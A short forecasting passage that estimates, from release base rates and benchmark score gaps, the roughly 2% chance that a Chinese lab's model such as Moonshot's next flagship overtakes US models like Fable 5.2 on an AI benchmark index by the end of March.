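At the pace of the past year and a half, the five labs should launch five to seven flagships in these 116 days, so the base rate is between 15% and 19%. If Moonshot keeps to its recent intervals, its next flagship is due in the second half of January, shortly before the Lunar New Year on 6 February.

That figure is too high, because the formula ignores how far behind the Chinese models are. K3.1 Pro's gain of 11 points over K3 was unusually large, and passing Fable 5.2 would take a gain of 20, to 66. The chance of such a jump by the end of March is perhaps 10%. US models will probably improve by then too, since first place on the Index changed hands about once a month between April and November. If a Chinese model that reached 66 had a 20% chance of still being ahead of every US model, the forecast would be 10% × 20%, or 2%.

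The two inputs are judgements, and anything from 1% to 4% would be defensible. On 26 October, the day before version 5 came out, a forecast of 20% for the following four months would have been reasonable too.
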